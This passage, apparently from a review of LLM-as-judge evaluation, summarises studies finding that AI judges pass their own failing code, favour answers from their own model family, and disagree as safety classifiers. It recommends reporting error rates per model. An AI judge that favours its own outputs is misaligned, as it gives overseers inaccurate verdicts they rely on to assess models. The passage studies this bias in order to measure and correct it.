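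One reason error rates differ is that the judge may be related to the model it is judging. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve judges give yes-or-no verdicts on whether outputs met specific criteria. On programming tasks, where automatic tests determined the right answers, eight of the judges were significantly more likely to pass code that had failed the tests if they had written it. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to do so, despite an overall accuracy of 97%. A single accuracy figure, balanced or plain, would not show this bias. On a medical benchmark, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to ten points. However, some judges there were harsher on their own answers, and the reference verdicts came from a majority vote of five of the twelve judges.

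The bias can extend to other models from the judge's family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, compared four families of open models, using a judge from each family to choose the better of two answers. Each judge favored its own family's answers more than the other three judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Text from the judge's own family was also more predictable to it, and controlling for this removed 61% of the effect. Hiding a model's name from the judge may therefore not be enough to prevent the bias. Caldwell and colleagues hid the names, but their judge and three of the eight models it assessed were Claude models. Their audit of 100 runs was too small to show whether the judge's error rates were the same for all eight.

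Other results are mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT judges gave higher scores to their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The study of recommended titles found almost the same net error for its judge's own vendor (−4.1 points) as for the other three models (−3.9 points). *MHSafeEval* (2026), which assesses AI counsellors, found no sign of favouritism when a judge from another family rechecked the verdicts. That check is weak, because the two judges agreed on at most about 60% of replies for any counsellor, and the agreement rate doesn't show which judge was wrong when they disagreed.

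A classifier's error rates can also differ between models because models write differently. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used two judges to label the same responses from six models. The judges' agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.42 on one model to −0.24 on another, where they disagreed more often than chance would predict. One judge, Llama Guard, flagged refusals that named the dangerous topic, so a model that explains its refusals would look less safe than one that refuses in a few words. The study's conclusion about differences between models changed depending on which judge was used.

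Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five families reduced self-preference but didn't remove it. Fiedler recommends labelling some responses from every model being compared, then reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with an interval for the difference in J. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that the error rates are equal. If the interval clearly excludes zero, the models need separate corrections, and if J is also low for one of them, Fiedler advises weakening the claim.
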